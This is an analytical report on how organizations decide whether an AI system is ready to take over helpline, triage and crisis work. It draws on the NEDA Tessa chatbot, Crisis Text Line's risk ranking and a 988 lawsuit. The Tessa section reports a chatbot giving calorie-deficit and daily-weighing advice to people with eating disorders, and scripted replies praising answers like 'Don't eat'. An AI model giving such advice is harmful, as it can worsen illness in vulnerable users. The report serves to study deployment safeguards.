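# How organizations decide an AI system is ready to take over a care or safety role

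## What a readiness decision is and what evidence it can rest on

A readiness decision is an organization's decision that an AI system may take over all or part of a role that people have been doing. Helplines, customer service departments, courts, law firms and hospitals have all made such decisions. The person deciding may be an executive, a court administrator or a member of a hospital committee. The deploying organization is the body that uses the system with the public, patients or clients. The vendor is the company that supplies or runs the system, though some organizations build their own. Capability evidence is anything offered to show that the system can do the work, from a sales claim to a randomised trial.

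### Roles and tasks

A role is the whole job a person does, including noticing trouble, passing cases on and answering for mistakes. A task is one piece of that job. If someone contacts a crisis line to ask where to find an affordable therapist, replying is one task, and a chatbot with a good directory could do it.

The 988 Lifeline is the United States' national suicide and crisis service, which local centres staff by phone, chat and text. Its *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation. If the caller reports suicidal thoughts in the past few days, the counsellor completes a safety assessment. If the danger is imminent, the counsellor works with the caller to find the least invasive way to keep them safe, and can consult a supervisor, whom the centre must have available during all operating hours. Sending emergency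 services against the caller's wishes is a last resort. A centre that does so must confirm that they reached the person, and a supervisor reviews the case, ideally within 72 hours. Follow-up for people with current suicidal thoughts had been a recommended practice for a decade before 988 Lifeline (2023) made it a requirement.

A demonstration in which a chatbot names three affordable therapists covers only one part of a helpline counsellor's job, answering questions. When a helpline replaces its counsellors, the system or a remaining staff member must take over each of their other tasks, or nobody will do them.

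*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job as two tasks. AI can either help a worker with one of them or do that task alone and leave the other to a human. Which happens depends on how costly it is to split the tasks. The paper is about employment and pay, but its reasoning also applies to safety. A helpline counsellor answers a question and notices danger in the same conversation, often from the same sentence, so a helpline that has AI answer the questions cannot easily rely on a person to notice the danger.

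An organization can also go from using AI to assist staff to using it to replace them without ever deciding to. According to *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026), AI more often automates selected tasks than whole occupations, and displacement follows when the remaining human tasks become too few or too intermittent to sustain a dedicated post. Evidence gathered while staff worked with the system then no longer applies. A study of nurses using a system measures the nurses' corrections along with the system's errors, so it reveals little about how the system performs alone.

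### The basic measures

Noticing danger is the helpline task where a mistake does the most harm. In a hypothetical example, 20 of 1,000 callers are in danger, and the helpline measures how well an AI system notices them by comparing it with the counsellors on the same calls.

| | AI system | Counsellors |
|---|---|---|
| Callers flagged as urgent | 60 | 120 |
| Flagged and in danger | 16 | 18 |
| In danger but not flagged | 4 | 2 |
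| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 27% | 15% |
| All callers ranked correctly | 95.2% | 89.6% |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system catches, here 16 of 20. Positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that are correct, here 16 of 60. The four callers in danger it missed are examples of under-triage, or ranking a case as less urgent than it is. The counsellors' column shows the human baseline, which is how well the people now doing the work perform on the same measure.

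The system is more accurate overall than the counsellors, but it misses twice as many people in danger. A system that never flagged anybody would be even more accurate, at 98%, though it would miss everyone in danger. Whether the counsellors' two extra catches justify their extra false alarms depends on what a false alarm leads to. The false alarms are easier to justify if each one leads to ten minutes with a supervisor than if it sends police to someone's door.

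People face the same trade-off. On NHS 111, England's urgent-care phone line, call handlers without medical training rank each case first, and a clinician, typically a nurse, then reassesses about half of the callers. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, linked 98,946 of these twice-ranked calls to hospital records. The handlers had ranked 93.5% of the callers who went to an emergency department in the following day as needing care within six hours, compared with 80.4% for the clinicians. But the handlers also raised more false alarms. About 21% of the callers they ranked as needing care within two hours went to an emergency department, compared with 46% for the clinicians. Attendance is an imperfect measure of need, because people are more likely to go if they are advised to.

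The denominator matters as much as the measure. Of the callers whom a hospital admitted within a day, clinicians in that study had ranked 1,477 as less urgent than "within six hours". Those callers made up 1.5% of all calls, or 18.6% of admissions, and a vendor with a similar record could truthfully quote either figure. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* reports the same pattern from a systematic review, in which telephone triage was safe for 97% of all patients, 89% of highly urgent ones and 46% in high-risk groups.

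Human baselines can also be low. In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* (Derkx, Rethans and colleagues, 2008), trained people posed as patients in 357 calls to 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres. Staff chose the right urgency in 58% of calls and underestimated it in 41%. They were right 96% of the time about an adult with a simple nosebleed, but only 2% of the time when the adult had also noticed bruises, a possible sign of something life-threatening. Most had not asked the questions that distinguish the two cases, so their success with the simple one owed little to judgement. Of the 153 calls in which the patient needed to be seen that evening, staff said so in 17, a sensitivity of 11%. The scenarios left out emergencies, which such staff are known to handle better. Even so, a chatbot that only matched the staff on these cases would have been unsafe despite meeting the human baseline.

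A helpline that has never measured its staff's performance has no baseline to compare an AI system against. ICT&health's *AI is not IT. Things to consider when implementing AI* (2026), a guide for hospitals, recommends establishing a baseline before introducing the system.

### Kinds of evidence, from the sales claim to live use

Capability evidence differs in how close it comes to the conditions of the job. A vendor's claim is the furthest from those conditions. It describes what the product is for and may be true, but the vendor profits from the sale. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* looked for published evidence on 36 marketed devices that read eye images. Seven had no peer-reviewed evidence, and eight more had a single validation study each. Only 38% of the 131 studies it found were independent of the manufacturer.

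A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or cases on which systems are scored. It lets a buyer compare products on equal terms, but it doesn't include the buyer's own users, staff or procedures. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) argues that many organizations have no evaluation staff and fall back on whatever scores are available, which look rigorous but give weak guidance about a particular deployment. According to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, radiology models that beat people on benchmarks struggle to repeat the result in hospitals, and diagnosis takes up only a minority of a radiologist's time.

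Testing a system on past records with known outcomes is inexpensive and can cover thousands of cases. If the records come from the organization deploying the system, this is a form of local validation, meaning a test on that organization's people, records and working conditions. But old records are tidier than live ones, and they don't show how people react to the system.

A closer test of a system that holds conversations is to have people play the users, as the Dutch researchers did. Developers now often use another AI model instead, which is far cheaper. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, checked this substitution by having 451 people carry out 165 airline and retail service tasks that simulated customers normally perform. The simulated customers were too cooperative, which inflated the system's success rate. They gave their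 information early and quietly changed course when the system made a mistake, whereas real people pushed back. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that tests with simulated users understated success on the hardest tasks and overstated it on moderately hard ones, so a buyer cannot correct a simulated score simply by lowering it. Paid human role-players are better, though people acting out a crisis from a script may still behave differently from people in a real one.

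In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases while nobody acts on its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports one for a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. The team measured the area under the curve, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen other case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model reached 0.90 on past records but fell to 0.50 on live patients and marked every kidney as obstructed, mainly because the old images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Once the team converted the new files, the figure rose to about 0.85. A retrained model then scored 0.91 or better in a second silent trial, and no clinician had seen a wrong prediction in the meantime.

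*High Time for Pathology AI* points out that silent trials cannot directly establish savings in workload or reporting time, because nobody is using the output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials from 2015 to 2025, and far more of them reported technical scores than checked the system's outputs against what turned out to be true of the patients. Silent trials are also better suited to systems that rank cases than to chatbots. A chatbot's replies change what the caller writes next, so running it silently alongside a counsellor's conversations tests whether it spots danger in a message but hardly tests how it would handle a conversation itself.

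A limited pilot puts the system to real use with a small group and gives the organization its first chance to see how people behave when they depend on the system's answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends silent running for high-risk uses, and limited rollouts with stopping criteria fixed in advance where a system directly influences what people do. Together, such steps make a staged handover, in which each expansion of the system's authority requires evidence from the previous step. A small pilot gives little evidence about rare events. At the rate in the invented example, 100 callers would include about two in danger.

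A randomised trial assigns people by chance to the system or to the usual service, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the system if it is larger than chance would produce. This is the most direct test of whether people end up better off. It is slow and expensive, and its result is specific to the version, setting and division of labour that the researchers tested. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* places randomised trials fifth in a six-stage sequence for heart-drug advice, after silent validation and early studies with clinicians.

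The last stage, monitoring after launch, is the only one that covers real users over months and years, and it can catch a decline that no earlier test could have foreseen. But it observes people already exposed to the system, and it misses callers whom the system wrongly reassured unless somebody follows them up. There is little research on how to monitor well. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found 18 studies of clinical AI after development, and only some monitored a system in live use.

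The strength of evidence and its closeness to real use are separate qualities. A hospital may learn less about its own wards from a randomised trial on other patients in another country than from a month of running the system silently on those wards, without using its output in care.

### Rule-based chatbots and generative models

A rule-based chatbot uses a decision tree or keyword matching to choose from replies written in advance, so a reviewer can read every sentence it will ever send. It typically fails by misclassifying the user's message and sending a reply that does not fit. A generative model composes new text for each reply. It handles unexpected wording far better, but nobody can read its replies beforehand, and it can hallucinate, which means presenting a false statement as fact.

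Evidence about one kind of chatbot, rule-based or generative, does not transfer to the other. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies of chatbots for depression and anxiety. Rule-based chatbots had a small effect on depression (0.27, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium). The estimate for generative chatbots was higher, at 0.41, but its uncertainty range, from −0.73 to 1.55, includes both serious harm and great benefit. The review also excluded people at risk of suicide, so neither figure applies to a crisis line.

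Generative systems are also harder to keep unchanged. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* notes that model providers release new versions, organizations adjust their instructions to the model, and the documents it draws on change. Any of these changes can leave the deploying organization with a system it has not tested, even though the system's name is the same. The remedy is change control, a rule that nobody may alter a tested system without notice, approval and a new test.

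### Questions to put to each decision

The same five questions apply to a helpline, a bank and a hospital.

1. What did the organization hand over? The announcement may name a task when the staff who left were doing a role.
2. What evidence did it have in hand on the day it decided? Studies that appeared later can show whether the decision was right, but not whether it was careful.
3. Did that evidence concern the same system, the same users and the same job? A good trial of an earlier version, or of a milder group of patients, fails here.
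4. What happened next? A court's finding, a company's own figures and an allegation in a lawsuit deserve different degrees of trust, and a decision that seems to have gone well needs the same checking as one that failed.
5. Who noticed? It may have been the organization's own monitoring, or it may have been a user, a journalist or an outside researcher.

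## The eating disorders helpline and the Tessa chatbot

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US non-profit, opened a helpline in 1999 that answered phone calls, texts and online messages. Morris (2023), in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*, reported that six paid employees and about 200 volunteers handled contacts from nearly 70,000 people in 2022. NEDA told its staff and volunteers to expect a transition to a chatbot called Tessa. It then took Tessa offline for giving diet advice, and closed the helpline two days later, on 1 June 2023.

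### The decision to close the helpline

During the COVID-19 pandemic, contacts to the helpline more than doubled, and more of them came from people in crisis. In WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, a volunteer recalled a suicidal 11-year-old girl whose parents had told her they didn't believe in eating disorders.

NEDA's managers regarded such conversations as outside the helpline's purpose of giving information and referrals. Lauren Smolar, a NEDA vice president, said the volunteers had no crisis training. The managers also told volunteers that NEDA's insurance premiums had risen because it had become a mandated reporter, legally required to report dangers such as child abuse. They also cited waiting times. The helpline could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and a reply to a message could take 6 to 11 days.

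These were serious reasons to change the service, but they were not evidence that a chatbot could do the work. Some of the same suicidal people would probably message a chatbot on the same website.

The helpline's staff had formed a union, and on 27 March 2023 they notified NEDA that their vote had been certified. Four days later the board's chair, Geoff Craddock, told them on a call that NEDA would wind down the helpline, "with a transition to Tessa, the AI-assisted technology, expected around June 1". The same day NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, emailed the volunteers that NEDA would begin to pivot to "a moderated, fully automated resource, Tessa". Fortune (2023) reported that one of the staff, Abbie Harper, called the decision "union busting, plain and simple". NEDA denied any connection to the union, and Thompson said the board had been reviewing the helpline for three years. The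 timing is consistent with Harper's charge, but also with the board having made the decision before the vote.

NEDA later gave a different account. In a statement on 7 June, Thompson said that closing the helpline and offering Tessa were "two separate decisions" that "may have become conflated", and that NEDA had never meant to suggest that Tessa could provide the same human connection. Some evidence supports this. Tessa had been on NEDA's website since February 2022, more than a year before the announcement. The closing notice that NEDA posted for helpline users pointed them to its treatment finder, its screening test and outside crisis services, but not to Tessa, though the notice is undated and NEDA may have edited it after the shutdown. But what Craddock and Thompson said on 31 March, before there was any controversy, counts against NEDA's later account. If the decisions were separate,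 nobody at NEDA had judged Tessa ready for the helpline's users, even though Thompson had told the volunteers that it would serve "individuals and families".

### What the researchers had tested

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped lead the team that built Tessa with NEDA's funding. Tessa delivered a course called Body Positive, which had an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as thinness in the media, exercise and bingeing. The course was for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not have one. The researchers chose a rule-based chatbot and wrote the course's script themselves. Tessa ran on software from X2AI, which later renamed itself Cass.

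The main evidence that the course worked is a randomised trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), which assigned 700 women at high risk to either the chatbot or a waiting list.

| Outcome | Three months | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about weight and shape | 0.20 standard deviations lower than the waiting list | 0.19 lower |
| Overall eating disorder symptoms | 0.29 lower | No significant difference |
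| Odds of staying free of a clinical disorder | 2.37 times as high (95% interval 1.37 to 4.11) | 2.13 times as high (1.26 to 3.59) |

The chatbot made no difference to depression, anxiety or how far the women had adopted thinness as an ideal, and its effects on concern and symptoms were small. The odds of staying free of a disorder were 2.13 times as high in the chatbot group, but the difference in chances is smaller than that suggests. If 80% of the waiting list had stayed free of a disorder, for example, about 89.5% of the chatbot group would have done so. That would still be a worthwhile result for a cheap automated course.

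The trial compared people who used Tessa with people on a waiting list, so it cannot show how Tessa would compare with a person. The closest evidence comes from Student Bodies, the older online course that the team adapted into Body Positive. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues note that people who took Student Bodies did better with some guidance from a human moderator than without. The team automated the moderator because human moderators cost too much to reach large numbers of people.

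Chan and colleagues also describe how the team found and fixed Tessa's mistakes. Between September 2019 and May 2020, 2,409 people sent the chatbot 52,129 comments. Only 210 of them had gone through the study's screening survey. The rest arrived through social media, and some were anonymous, so these conversations resembled public use more closely than the trial did. Seven reviewers divided up the transcripts every month for six months and flagged any reply that seemed wrong. They had no scoring rubric, and the team did not measure how often two reviewers would agree.

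Some of Tessa's replies were dangerous because they had been scripted on the assumption that users would answer sensibly. When Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one answered, "When I was underweight and could see my bones." Tessa called it "awesome" that the user could recall feeling confident. Another user, invited to set a small goal for healthy eating, wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa told the user to "pat yourself on the back".

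The chatbot also had a crisis module, a general feature of X2AI's platform that responded to certain words. It went off nine times during the study. In one case, a user wrote that negative talk about her body was "only hurting myself", and Tessa asked whether she had thought about taking her life, then repeated itself until she gave up. A helpline would most need to know how many real crises the module missed, but Chan and colleagues don't report this.

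The team replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral wording and used software that classified comments as positive or negative to choose between replies. It rewrote unclear questions and switched off most of the platform's trigger words, but kept the crisis module. From 10 March 2020 onward, the reviewers read another 26,305 lines of user comments and found only several minor errors. The team could not fix some faults. For example, Tessa's new reply to "Don't eat" thanked the user for thinking about the question. It no longer praised the answer, but it still didn't address it.

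The reviews took little time. Each reviewer read 4,000 to 5,000 lines a month in two hours or less. Over the six months, the reading took at most 60 hours in total, and the team held eight one-hour meetings. If all seven reviewers attended every meeting, the total was under 120 hours of staff time, not counting the time needed to make the changes. Chan and colleagues advised continuing the reviews even after the program was final, because any change could introduce new faults. For example, after the team added a reminder message in January 2020, some users could no longer make the chatbot stop texting them.

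### How the public chatbot differed

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022, and Cass ran it free of charge. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), NEDA meant Tessa for visitors at risk of an eating disorder, not people who already had one. Later in 2022, Cass added a feature that answered questions with a generative model. By May 2023, Tessa differed from the chatbot in the studies in almost every way that affects safety.

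| | In the studies | On NEDA's website, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | In the trial, women at high risk of a disorder | Anyone who opened the page, including people with a history of eating disorders |
| Purpose | A prevention course in eight conversations | The course, plus answers to users' questions |
| Replies | Written in advance | Written in advance, plus new text from a generative model |
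| Checking | Seven reviewers read the transcripts every month | Cass corrected faults that people reported |
| Help for people with a disorder | Referral information, including NEDA's helpline | NEDA was closing its helpline |

The last row shows how much the research had relied on the helpline. When the screening survey suggested that a woman already had an eating disorder, the researchers excluded her and told her how to reach NEDA's treatment directory and helpline. The survey had a sensitivity of 90% for anorexia but only 55% for purging disorder, so even in the study, some people who needed that referral would not have received it.

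Tessa's trial was designed to test whether a course could help women who were still well. Researchers can also test a chatbot on people who are already ill. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a later randomised trial of a different rule-based chatbot with people waiting for eating disorder treatment.

### Two accounts of the upgrade

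NEDA and Cass gave conflicting accounts of who knew about the generative feature in WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). Michiel Rauws, Cass's founder and chief executive, said the feature was part of a "systems upgrade" in 2022 and that NEDA's contract covered it. Thompson said Cass had never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. She told The Wall Street Journal that NEDA had believed Tessa was still running on the original closed system.

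Both accounts could be true if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms but did not require Cass to announce them. A change-control clause would close that gap. When The Wall Street Journal asked whether Tessa had gained any AI component, Rauws replied that some of Cass's chatbots had generative features but did not say whether Tessa was one of them (*A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders*, 2023).

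Fitzsimmons-Craft, who no longer took part in Tessa's development, seems not to have known that Cass had altered the chatbot. In May 2023 she was still telling reporters that it had a limited set of replies and "can't go off the rails", which was true of the version her team had built.

NEDA had received at least one warning about Tessa. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders organization, supplied screenshots in which Tessa advised her to avoid "unhealthy" foods and to choose snacks such as fruit. NEDA passed them on, and the wording was quickly removed. Rauws later said that this text was scripted and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it. Both statements could be true if the text came from somewhere else on Cass's platform, which had supplied Tessa with general-purpose modules from the start. Either way, Tessa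 was sending users advice that the eating disorder specialists had not written, seven months before the scandal.

Rauws described a second incident, early in 2023, in which NEDA told Cass that an answer from the generative feature broke its guidelines. Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant, and Rauws declined to give details, citing the user's privacy. If he is right, someone at NEDA had seen the new feature's output before the March announcement, though perhaps without realising that a generative model had written it.

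### Maxwell's test and the shutdown

Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in the eating disorders field who had been ill herself for years, tried Tessa in late May, prompted by news of the helpline's closure. She first asked, "How do you support folks with eating disorders?" The answer included resources for "healthy eating habits", and she asked for more detail. Over 35 minutes, Tessa recommended that she lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, run a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories, and weigh herself every day. Doctors told The Wall Street Journal that such advice can be reasonable for someone who needs to lose weight for health reasons but is inappropriate for someone with a disorder such as anorexia.

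Maxwell, who had criticised NEDA before, said its officials called her claims a lie on social media and deleted the post after she sent screenshots. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, got similar advice when she tried Tessa. NEDA took the chatbot down on 30 May, less than a day after receiving Maxwell's screenshots.

Rauws defended Tessa's general record, saying that it drew on authoritative sources, attached disclaimers to its generated answers and had told the person asking about weight loss to consult a healthcare provider. Cass counted about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 that people exchanged with Tessa over that holiday weekend, or 0.1%. That total includes the users' own messages and every greeting, and a single bad conversation can contain several bad messages, so the share of conversations that went wrong must have been higher than 0.1%. But many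 of those people were deliberately asking about weight loss to test Tessa, which would have raised the count above that of an ordinary weekend.

Thompson added that 5,200 people had used Tessa before then without complaining to NEDA, which is hard to reconcile with Ostroff's screenshots. Ostroff, Maxwell and Conason all work in the eating disorders field and recognised the advice as harmful, but a user who was ill might have followed it. There is evidence that Tessa gave dangerous advice, but the published accounts identify nobody it made ill, so its effect on users is unknown.

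### Which safeguard would have caught it

Change control would have caught the problem earliest, before any user saw a generated answer. By Thompson's account, NEDA would have refused the upgrade if Cass had asked. But this safeguard works only if the vendor recognises that a change matters and discloses it, and Rauws evidently regarded the upgrade as routine. A larger or longer trial of the original chatbot would not have helped, because that chatbot could not generate the advice Maxwell received.

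NEDA could have tested Tessa without Cass's help. Maxwell's first question was one any helpline user might ask, and following it up took no technical skill. A volunteer, Faith Fischetti, had also tried Tessa after the 31 March email, using questions she knew people brought to the helpline, and got unrelated links. If a few experienced volunteers had spent an afternoon asking such questions before the announcement, they would probably have found that Tessa could not do their job, and might well have found the diet advice too.

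Regular transcript review was the one safeguard that Tessa's developers had tried and recommended. At Cass's rate of one unhealthy message in 1,000, a reviewer who sampled 100 messages at random would have had only about a 10% chance of seeing one. Reading 3,000 would have raised the chance to 95% and taken at most an hour and a half at the speed of the reviewers in the development study. The real rate was probably lower in ordinary months, so the reviewer might have needed several sessions. The volume was manageable, however. Thompson described the holiday weekend's traffic as a 600% increase, which implies about 3,600 messages in a normal period of the same length.

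An even easier check was possible because Tessa was supposed to be rule-based. Every message it sent should have matched a line in the approved script, apart from details such as the user's name. A simple program comparing the two would have flagged the generative feature's first answer, whether or not it was harmful. NEDA would have needed Cass to share the message logs and the complete script.

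The October 2022 complaint was the best opportunity to find the problem. Removing the sentence about snacks fixed only that reply. Asking Fitzsimmons-Craft whether her team had written the sentence would have revealed that Tessa contained material from outside the tested course, and searching for the rest of that material could have uncovered the upgrade.

None of these checks would have made Tessa a substitute for the helpline. Even with the generative feature removed and every scripted reply working as intended, Tessa would still have been a course for young women at risk. It could not have helped a parent find treatment or talked with a suicidal 11-year-old. NEDA could have caught this mismatch just by comparing what its volunteers did with what the researchers had tested. In May 2023, Fitzsimmons-Craft herself told WHYY that Tessa was not "a listening ear, maybe like the helpline was".

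### What NEDA has offered since

Thompson said in June 2023 that Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the university researchers had revalidated all of its content. As of October 2026, the menus on NEDA's home page include a screening test, a treatment finder and a resource centre, but no chatbot or helpline. NEDA reports that more than 110,000 people completed the screening test in 2024, but this figure does not show how many of them went on to get help.

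By April 2025, NEDA's former helpline page directed people who wanted to talk to someone to phone lines run by other organizations. One of them, the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, took over NEDA's old phone number, which licensed therapists now answer on weekdays from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. Eastern time. The Alliance reported in *Helpline Acquisition & Expanded Services* (2023) that calls had risen 75% in a year and that it had hired more therapists to answer them. About a third of the people seeking help through its line were under 18, too young for the course that Tessa's developers had designed.

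## Suicide crisis lines and automated intake

Several American suicide crisis lines automated parts of their work years before NEDA put Tessa online, but people still did the counselling. On the 988 Lifeline, texters answer a few automated questions before a counsellor joins. Crisis Text Line uses software to rank its queue, and the Trevor Project uses it to simulate a distressed teenager so that trainees can practise. In each case, a trained person comes in after the software and can correct its mistakes if they arrive soon enough and know what has already happened.

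### How risk ranking works

Crisis Text Line, a charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message, reported handling more than 1.5 million conversations in 2025 (Crisis Text Line, 2026). At first, counsellors read all the waiting messages and decided for themselves who needed help most. "It was slow," the charity's chief data scientist, Bob Filbin, recalled in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Using Data to Help People in Distress Get Help Faster*.

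The first automatic ranking searched each texter's opening messages for 50 words, including "die", "cut" and "suicide", and moved anyone who used one to the top of the queue. Staff had chosen the words mostly by instinct, according to Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives*. The list would flag "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" but miss "I am walking towards the bridge". Tessa's crisis module also reacted to particular words and had similar trouble.

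A statistical model then replaced the list. It uses pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a phrase appears in high-risk conversations with how often it would appear there by chance. For example, a phrase that appeared in one in 1,000 conversations overall but one in 100 high-risk conversations would be ten times as common in the high-risk group as chance predicts, and would count strongly towards a high-risk classification. The charity trained the model on opening messages from past texters whom counsellors had rated as high-risk after the conversation.

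When the software misses someone, that person usually waits longer than they would have with no ranking. Suppose counsellors take one texter a minute and a man in danger is tenth in line, so he would wait ten minutes without ranking. If the software flags him and three people ahead of him, he waits four minutes. If it misses him and flags nine people behind him, they go first and he waits 19 minutes, or longer if more flagged texters arrive. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that waits also fell for other texters after the charity automated the sorting, which would partly offset the delay.

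Many ranking systems produce a probability, and somebody has to choose the cutoff above which a message counts as urgent. A researcher who worked on one such system, CMD-1, told Stanford HAI that the clinical teams who use it should make that choice, rather than the people who build it. CMD-1 flagged 97% of crisis messages and left 97% of the others unflagged. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 messages were crises, it would catch 97 of them and raise 297 false alarms. Lowering the cutoff might catch the remaining three, but the extra false alarms would make everyone in the urgent queue wait longer.

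### What Crisis Text Line published about accuracy

Crisis Text Line tested the statistical model on more than 45,000 new conversations and reported 90.2% accuracy, with 52% fewer false alarms than the keyword list and a 13% lower miss rate. This was local validation, but the charity published the result after the model was already in use and did not say whether the test came before the launch.

The figures also omit the most important number, the share of people at imminent risk whom the model missed. If the keyword list had missed 40 in every 100, a 13% reduction in misses would still leave about 35. The share missed can't be calculated from the 90.2% accuracy, because software that flagged nobody could score as high.

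The charity later switched to a set of neural networks and did report their sensitivity, meaning the share of people at severe imminent risk whom the software identified. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* puts it at 86% but gives no false-alarm rate. If one in 100 of the 1.5 million conversations in 2025 had involved such a risk, software with the same sensitivity would have missed about 2,100 of them at the start.

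Caring Magazine reported earlier that the software identified "over 80 percent" of texters with any suicidal thoughts from their first three messages. The charity defines imminent risk much more narrowly, requiring a desire to die, a specific plan, access to the means and a timeframe of 24 hours or less. The two percentages therefore can't show whether the software improved.

All of these tests probably share a weakness, because the charity treated the ratings counsellors gave after each conversation as the correct answers. Nobody rates a texter who gives up before a counsellor arrives, and those are the people a slow queue harms most. A counsellor who has seen the software's warning may also be more likely to rate the texter as high-risk, which would make the software look more accurate than it is.

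During a fourfold surge after the 2016 election, high-risk texters waited 39 seconds on average, and the charity later said it could answer 94% of them within five minutes. If "high-risk" means texters the software flagged, neither figure includes the people it missed.

The counsellor protects those people by assessing the level of risk of any texter who mentions suicidal thoughts. Crisis Text Line has kept that part of the role human. Its *Code of Conduct* forbids volunteers to use third-party AI in connection with texters' conversations for any purpose, including drafting replies. In August 2026 the charity also agreed to help Common Sense Media, which runs a youth AI safety institute, develop standards for how AI products respond to self-harm and suicidal users (Crisis Text Line, 2026).

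### The Trevor Project's simulated teenagers

The Trevor Project runs phone, chat and text crisis services for LGBTQ young people. With Google's help, it built the Crisis Contact Simulator, in which a generative model plays a young person in crisis. Google contributed $2.7 million and nearly 30 employees for six months, according to CrisisTalk, a publication about crisis services. The first persona, Riley, is an anxious and depressed teenager in North Carolina. According to The Trevor Project, trainees practise with the personas before moving on to role-plays led by staff.

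Hallucination matters less in training than on a live line, since details invented by Riley, the simulated teenager, cannot mislead anyone in danger. The main risk is that unrealistic practice prepares trainees badly. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers were too cooperative, and a simulated teenager with the same fault could leave trainees overconfident. The role-plays with staff give trainers a chance to notice this before a trainee talks to a real young person.

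The published evidence is about whether the simulator is convincing. Google's *How AI helps volunteers support LGBTQ youth in crisis* describes a scoring guide that Trevor staff used to rate whether a persona was sensible, specific and authentic, and whether the conversation met its learning objective. By then, a first group of staff had trained as counsellors with the tool. Sam Dorison, who helped create the tool and later co-founded ReflexAI, told CrisisTalk that it got "incredibly good reviews" from trainees and good ones from trainers and quality staff.

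None of this measures whether trainees counsel better afterwards. The Trevor Project could find out by giving the simulator to a random half of its trainees and having reviewers score everyone's first live conversations without knowing who had used it. That would take more reviewing than many services do. Lines for Life, an Oregon crisis line that also uses AI in training, says most American call centres listen to about 3% of their calls each month.

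The growth in volunteers can't be clearly attributed to the simulator. The Next Web (2021) reported that The Trevor Project had added 1,000 volunteers since introducing the simulator, but the organization credited a self-paced training programme with raising its capacity from 120 new counsellors a year to more than 1,000.

### The lawsuit over a contact with 988

WPXI's *Lawsuit accuses 988 Lifeline, care providers of systemic failures* (December 2026) reported that Lisa Zoroya had sued over the death of her husband, Anthony, in the Allegheny County Court of Common Pleas in Pennsylvania. The defendants include the 988 Lifeline, its administrator Vibrant Emotional Health, the hospital group UPMC and Resolve Crisis Center.

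The complaint alleges that Anthony Zoroya contacted 988 on 30 December 2024 and reached an automated system instead of a trained counsellor. He answered its prompts and allegedly indicated that he had access to the means he intended to use. The system then connected him with a counsellor, and the two communicated until he stopped replying. According to the complaint, nobody requested a wellness check or tried to follow up. He was found dead the next day. No court has ruled on these allegations, and WPXI's report includes no reply from the defendants.

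WPXI described only an "automated system". In the trade magazine Firehouse, Nicol (2026, *Allegheny County, PA, Firefighter Found Dead*) called it an AI chatbot that asked the firefighter about his pain level and a survey after he had detailed his plan.

The description fits 988's ordinary intake process. According to 988 Lifeline's *What to expect 988*, a person who texts the line replies "next" to accept the terms of service, completes a brief survey, and receives a waiting message with optional questions. A counsellor then joins and asks whether the person is safe. CrisisTalk reported that the Lifeline was already using a survey before online chats in 2017 and 2018, and that nearly 84% of the chatters researchers studied disclosed current or recent suicidal thoughts in it. A fixed list of questions would also explain why a question about pain followed the description of a plan, because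 each question appears regardless of the previous answer. The system was therefore probably a scripted survey and not a generative model, though only Vibrant's records or the transcript could confirm this.

If so, the case is not evidence about whether AI is ready for crisis work. But it raises the question, for any line that automates its intake, of whether a dangerous answer changes what happens next. 988's structure makes that harder to guarantee. Vibrant builds the technology and trains the counsellors, while local centres answer the texts and backup centres take those the local ones cannot (988 Lifeline, 2025). One organization's software may therefore collect an answer that a counsellor at another organization needs to see. Vibrant could test this by sending practice texts that mention a plan or access to means, then checking what appears on the counsellor's screen and how quickly somebody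 responds.

The alleged failure to follow up came after the automated stage, when a counsellor was already involved. The 988 network had required follow-up for people with current suicidal thoughts since 2023, so the court may have to consider how that rule applies to someone who stops responding. The network's supervisory reviews might not catch such a case, because a conversation triggers a review only if someone asks for emergency services.

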